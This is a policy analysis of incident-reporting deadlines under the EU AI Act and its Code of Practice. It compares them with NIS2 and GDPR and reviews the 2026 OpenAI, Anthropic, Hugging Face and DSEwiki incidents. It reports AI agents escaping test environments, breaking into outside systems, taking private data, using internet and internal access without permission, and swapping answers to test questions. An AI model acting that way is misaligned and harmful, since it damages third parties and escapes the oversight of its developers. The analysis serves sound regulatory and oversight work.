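The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) introduced the fixed deadlines in response to comments on the second draft. Commenters had asked for clearer timelines and for clarity about how much evidence should trigger a report, and some had objected to the passage about easily identifiable incidents. The drafters responded, "we have adapted the serious incident reporting requirements in Article 73". This adaptation accounts for the limits of two, ten and fifteen days, which go back through Article 73 to medical device law.

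The Code's five-day limit, four-weekly updates and final report 60 days after resolution do not come from Article 73, and the drafters' note does not explain them. The note records agreement among stakeholders that "a tiered reporting system may be appropriate", but a tier could be a level of severity or a stage in a sequence. The Code's sequence looks like NIS2's, down to the names "intermediate report" and "final report". It looks at least as much like that of DORA, the EU's financial-sector law, which requires an initial notification, an intermediate report and a final report. None of the Code's intervals matches those in NIS2, and without a statement from the drafters, the similar sequence does not show that they modelled the Code on NIS2.

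The evidence for the GDPR is weaker still. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, likens the Code's principle that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing to the GDPR's approach to breach notification. The comparison is the firm's own, and NIS2 has a closer parallel, a rule that notifying does not increase liability. The NIS2 rule is law, whereas the Code records an understanding among companies and would not bind a court hearing a victim's claim. The firm doubts whether the Code's principle will hold in practice.

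Between March and July 2025 the drafters brought the ten-day category into line with Article 73 by limiting it to deaths. A severe injury that the victim survives now falls under the 15-day limit. They also extended the suspicion test to all four categories and removed "immediately" from each deadline. Under the third draft, a provider that had all the facts on the second day would have had to report then, whereas the final deadlines would let it wait until the fifteenth, subject only to the general promise to avoid undue delay.

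### The reporting template

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the information Commitment 9 requires, and providers can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission issued the template in PDF and Word and said it would promote consistent and transparent reporting (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, 2025).

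The template has no clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which act legal would have expected given the sequence of reports in the Code. The Commission's September 2025 draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), already had boxes for initial, follow-up, combined and final reports, although Article 73 doesn't require staged reporting. That form also has a space for the "manufacturer awareness date". "Manufacturer" is a term from product law, whereas the AI Act uses "provider", so the wording may be left over from a medical device form.

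A provider can easily work around the missing field by writing "intermediate report" at the top of the document. The omission matters more to the AI Office, which will have to match several reports to one incident and check that each arrived on time.

### One theft under three sets of rules

Suppose an AI company has signed the Code and sells access to its model through a cloud service that NIS2 covers. Over a weekend, an intruder copies the model's weights and a database of customers' personal data. The company investigates an alert and becomes aware of both thefts on Monday 1 March 2027 at 09:00. For simplicity, assume that this moment counts as awareness under all three regimes, and that the company files each report on the last day allowed.

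| Due | Report | What the company could plausibly know |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 09:00 | NIS2 early warning | Someone has taken the files, the act looks criminal, and there are customers in several countries |
| Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | NIS2 incident notification and GDPR notification | A rough number of customers, the kinds of data, the account the intruder used and some technical traces |
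| Saturday 6 March | Code initial report | Which version of the model is gone, a provisional chain of events and the first countermeasures |
| Saturday 3 April | Code intermediate report | Most of the intruder's route, and whether the weights have appeared online |
| Sunday 4 April | NIS2 progress report | Much the same as the day before |
| Sunday 30 May | NIS2 final report | The likely root cause and the lasting repairs |
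| Tuesday 29 June | Code final report | All nine items, as far as anyone can establish them |

The table doesn't adjust for the EU's general rules on time limits, which could add an hour to the early deadlines and might move some weekend deadlines to a working day. The GDPR notification would be due on Friday 5 March under the proposed 96-hour limit.

In the first week the company writes four reports for three authorities, all based on one investigation. The AI Office is notified last, two days after the CSIRT and the data protection authority receive fairly detailed notifications. The delay hardly matters for expelling the intruder, since the CSIRT is better placed to help with that. But the AI Office is the body most likely to understand what an outsider could do with the weights, and a warning to other AI developers would be most useful while the intruder may still be trying the same method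 on them. Under the second draft, the company could have forwarded Thursday's NIS2 notification to the AI Office.

The GDPR sets no further dates, although the company may also have to inform the customers.

By early April the company is still dealing with the incident, so it sends the CSIRT a progress report instead of a final one, having sent the AI Office an intermediate report the day before. The Code counts the four weeks from the initial report, which puts companies that report early at a slight disadvantage because their next deadline also comes sooner. If this company had reported to the AI Office on Wednesday 3 March, its intermediate report would have been due on 31 March.

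On Friday 30 April the company treats the incident as resolved. It has closed the intruder's way in, replaced its passwords and keys, helped the affected customers and reassessed the danger from the stolen weights. It has not recovered the weights and probably never will, because the thief can keep copies. The company can still call the incident resolved because the Code's definition includes the words "if possible". If it had taken two days longer, it would have had to submit a second intermediate report on 1 May.

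If the company also finishes handling the incident for NIS2 purposes on 30 April, it must send one final report to the CSIRT by 30 May and another to the AI Office by 29 June. The extra month is hard to justify here, because the root cause of the break-in is the same in both reports. The report to the AI Office also covers the model outputs that led to the incident, but there may be none after a theft by a human intruder. Those outputs would matter far more if the model had copied its own weights out of the company's network. The company would then have to reconstruct what the model was asked to do, what it did instead and which safeguards failed, and 60 days might be too short.

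## When the deadline starts: the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI program that works without a person guiding each step.) OpenAI informed the European Commission. The Code of Practice gives signatories such as OpenAI five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI's published account includes enough dates to compare its speed with that deadline.

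### How quickly OpenAI reported

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents cause an outage in its own systems; it later resumes the tests |
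| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| On or before 21 July | OpenAI informs the Commission |
| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full technical report |

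The date of the notice to the Commission is an inference. Reuters quotes a Commission official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public" (Foo, 2026).

The five-day period that started on 20 July ended on 25 July, so OpenAI gave notice at least four days early. It would have been on time even if the period had started on 16 July, when it could have read Hugging Face's announcement. The notice was also fast by NIS2's standards, since a 24-hour early warning would have been due on 21 July.

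It is less clear whether the notice counted as the initial report required by the Code, which must contain seven items of information. The official said both companies would supply more information and that the Commission might "follow up more formally". If the notice did count, OpenAI's first intermediate report was due by 18 August, about a week before the company published its technical findings.

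OpenAI looks slower if awareness began earlier. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports OpenAI's position that it became aware only after Hugging Face's disclosure. That is true of the break-in itself, but one of OpenAI's teams had seen warning signs in late May. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the 5 July response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. By then the agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services, which could arguably have been a reportable breach in its own right.

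The Code's deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware of an incident, but it does not specify whose knowledge inside a large company counts. It also lacks a warning like the EDPB's that a controller can violate the GDPR by ignoring an alert.

Outside investigators have checked only part of this chronology. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, according to the introduction to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (beSpacific, 2026). They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, which Greenblatt (2026) describes as the period OpenAI defined as in scope. Their work therefore covers the break-in well, but the dates that matter most for the deadline, in late May and from 19 to 21 July, rest mainly on OpenAI's own account.

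### RubyGems, a German wiki and Anthropic

OpenAI filed no formal report about the incident involving RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, reports that independent researchers had revealed a week earlier that OpenAI agents targeted the registry in May. The researchers said the agents had looked for a way to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

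If OpenAI is right about the facts, there was probably nothing to report. The agents attempted a breach if the researchers are right, and whether an attempt is reportable depends on how the Act is read. There is no report whose timing can be checked against the five-day deadline.

In another case, OpenAI agents left about 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers, where they swapped answers to test questions. Researchers published their findings on 4 September. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters, "We have indeed received an incident report" (The Star, *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site*, 2026). But Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Regnier's statement is the better evidence on whether a report existed by 7 September. Euractiv may have meant that OpenAI had not reported the incident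 before the story broke.

Regnier would not say when the report arrived, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI avoided "undue delay". The agents took over the site in the spring, and OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the research came out, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

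OpenAI said publicly that it had handled the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning that a model behaved in ways its developer did not intend. It had handled the Hugging Face incident under its ordinary security incident procedures. Security teams are used to legal deadlines, while researchers who study odd model behaviour may not think of their findings as reportable. The label a company gives an event in the first days could therefore determine whether anyone starts tracking the reporting deadline.

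Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. It too had informed the Commission before going public. Foo does not give the date on which Anthropic learned of its models' involvement, so it is impossible to tell when the five-day limit would have expired.

### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, days after both companies had come forward. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), its main powers are to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures. The Commission can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

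The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

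By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 24 November 2026) reports that the Commission later asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their safety and security practices since. The Commission also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

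If the reporting duty had worked as intended, the AI Office would not have needed to ask the first of those questions, because it would already know how many serious incidents there were. It may be asking because it suspects that the companies' threshold for reporting is higher than its own.

Lawyers disagree about what the Commission could do if it found a violation. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. But Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Scannell's practical point is stronger, that a withdrawal may achieve little if people can still reach the model over the internet.

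### Does the Act require a report?

Lawyers also disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident at all. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably falls outside the reporting rules. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Küsters reads Article 55 as applying only to providers of models already on the market. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had not released.

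*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about this incident but warns that future ones may not be reportable. This case may be easier than a later one because it involved a released model. OpenAI's account shows that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is a released product available in Europe. The exemption for unreleased models does not obviously protect a provider whose released model took part. If the research model had acted alone, Küsters' argument would be much stronger.

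Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data and check that a system complies with the law. An agent's accidental escape into real systems does not fit that definition well.

The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident individually. Recital 97 in the Act's preamble gives this some support, because it exempts a company's own model from the obligations only if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if people's rights are not affected. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, said the Commission's answer did not provide enough legal certainty. Lagodinsky wants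 the Commission to clarify the exemption soon, and thinks the Act will need changing if the exemption covers escapes.

Even if the Act covers the model, the event must be a "serious incident", which requires one of the harms listed in Article 3(49). The Hugging Face break-in might qualify because the agents obtained what OpenAI calls "limited private data", and data protection is a fundamental right. A lawyer could also argue that the break-in seriously harmed property, though Article 3(49) does not say whether compromised servers count. The wiki incident fits the definition less easily. Hennis (2026) goes through the definition in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* and finds no harm that clearly applies. Hennis suggests that OpenAI could report anyway because, under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

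The Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches does not depend on which of those harms occurred, so the Hugging Face case looks straightforward for a signatory. But a voluntary code cannot add to a company's legal duties, so a signatory could still rely on the Act's narrower definition, though it would be going back on a promise to its regulator. Borak mentions hacking incidents involving models from Meta, which has not signed the Code.

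### Why an AI incident is harder to recognise

Hugging Face reported a break-in to the police and then announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Under the GDPR and NIS2, too, the organisation that suffers the breach or outage reports it and can leave the cause for a later report. It can usually see that something is wrong long before it knows why.

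Under the Code, the company whose model was involved reports the incident, and its reporting period starts only when it connects the model to the incident. This can take time, because the victim may not know that an AI agent caused the damage, let alone whose, and the developer may not know that anyone was harmed, even though it has records of what its agents did. OpenAI made the connection four days after Hugging Face's announcement, and only because an alert about its own systems prompted it to look. In the RubyGems and wiki cases, outside researchers made the connection public months after the events.

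The EU copied its reporting channel for AI incidents from product law on medical devices, including the deadlines and the event that starts them, which is harm that someone has traced to a product. This works for a pacemaker because when a patient is injured, the hospital knows which device was in use and who made it, so the manufacturer mostly has to work out whether the device was at fault. An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's server doesn't identify its maker, so the harm is harder to trace to a product.

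### Three ways to hear sooner

The simplest change would be to require a short notice to the AI Office within 24 hours, modelled on the NIS2 early warning. This would have made almost no difference in the Hugging Face case if the deadline ran from the same moment of awareness, because OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July and had informed the Commission by the next day. The delay occurred earlier, during the roughly seven weeks between the first warning signs and the alert of 19 July.

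A 24-hour notice would have mattered if a containment failure were enough to trigger it. OpenAI would then have had to file one in late May, when its team saw agents using the internet without permission, or at the latest on 6 July, a day after it opened the security incident. Agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. A regulator might have asked whether the tests should resume so quickly, but it would have had only a few days and might well have accepted OpenAI's repairs.

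Such a rule would amount to requiring reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count them as incidents. The AI Act leaves them out, and the Code takes a middle position. Hennis notes that signatories must use information about near misses when they identify risks, and that near misses can oblige them to reassess their safety framework or update their reports on a model. So the companies already have to collect some of this information, but the AI Office may see it only in the final report on a later serious incident.

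The main objection is that there would be too many reports. Greenblatt says that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board in a single week. Küsters argues that, in monitoring, a warning sign that appears across millions of test runs is of little use as an alarm. If every agent that probed the edge of its test environment led to a report, the reports would be of little use to the AI Office for the same reason. A narrower trigger would help, such as a model gaining access to any outside system without permission. That would cover Hugging Face, the Anthropic cases and perhaps RubyGems, depending on whose account is correct. The wiki case would remain doubtful, since anyone may edit the wiki. This trigger also resembles the one for reporting a personal data breach, because a company can recognise unauthorised access before it knows whether anyone was harmed.

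American states have mostly focused on how quickly developers must report. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets 72 hours, the same as the GDPR. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, both laws and a similar one in Illinois define the term identically, and three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. LawAI considers it far from clear that the Hugging Face break-in triggered any of these laws. California's 24-hour deadline is shorter than any in the Code, but it would not have applied to a break-in that put nobody in physical danger.

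Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, made a similar criticism to Fortune (2026) after the wiki story broke. OpenAI had promised a voluntary framework for disclosing such events, but Johnston wants legislators to widen existing laws so that the public hears about the next incident whichever company is responsible. But UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) quotes the business scholar Laseter, who warns that badly designed rules could discourage voluntary reporting and leave governments knowing less. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident within about a day of making the connection, whereas a company that expects early disclosure to bring an investigation may take longer to decide it is sure.

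Early reports would also contain less. Regnier said of the wiki report that companies must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they plan to take. Few could manage that in 24 hours. Küsters at first read the Hugging Face incident as a single model cheating on a test, and changed that view after OpenAI staff explained on 5 August how many agents had shared their methods. A regulator acting on the first reading would have misunderstood the problem too. NIS2 requires very little on the first day and leaves the assessment until the third. If the EU added a 24-hour notice to the Code, it would need to keep the notice just as short and accept false alarms, which the GDPR's incentives also encourage.
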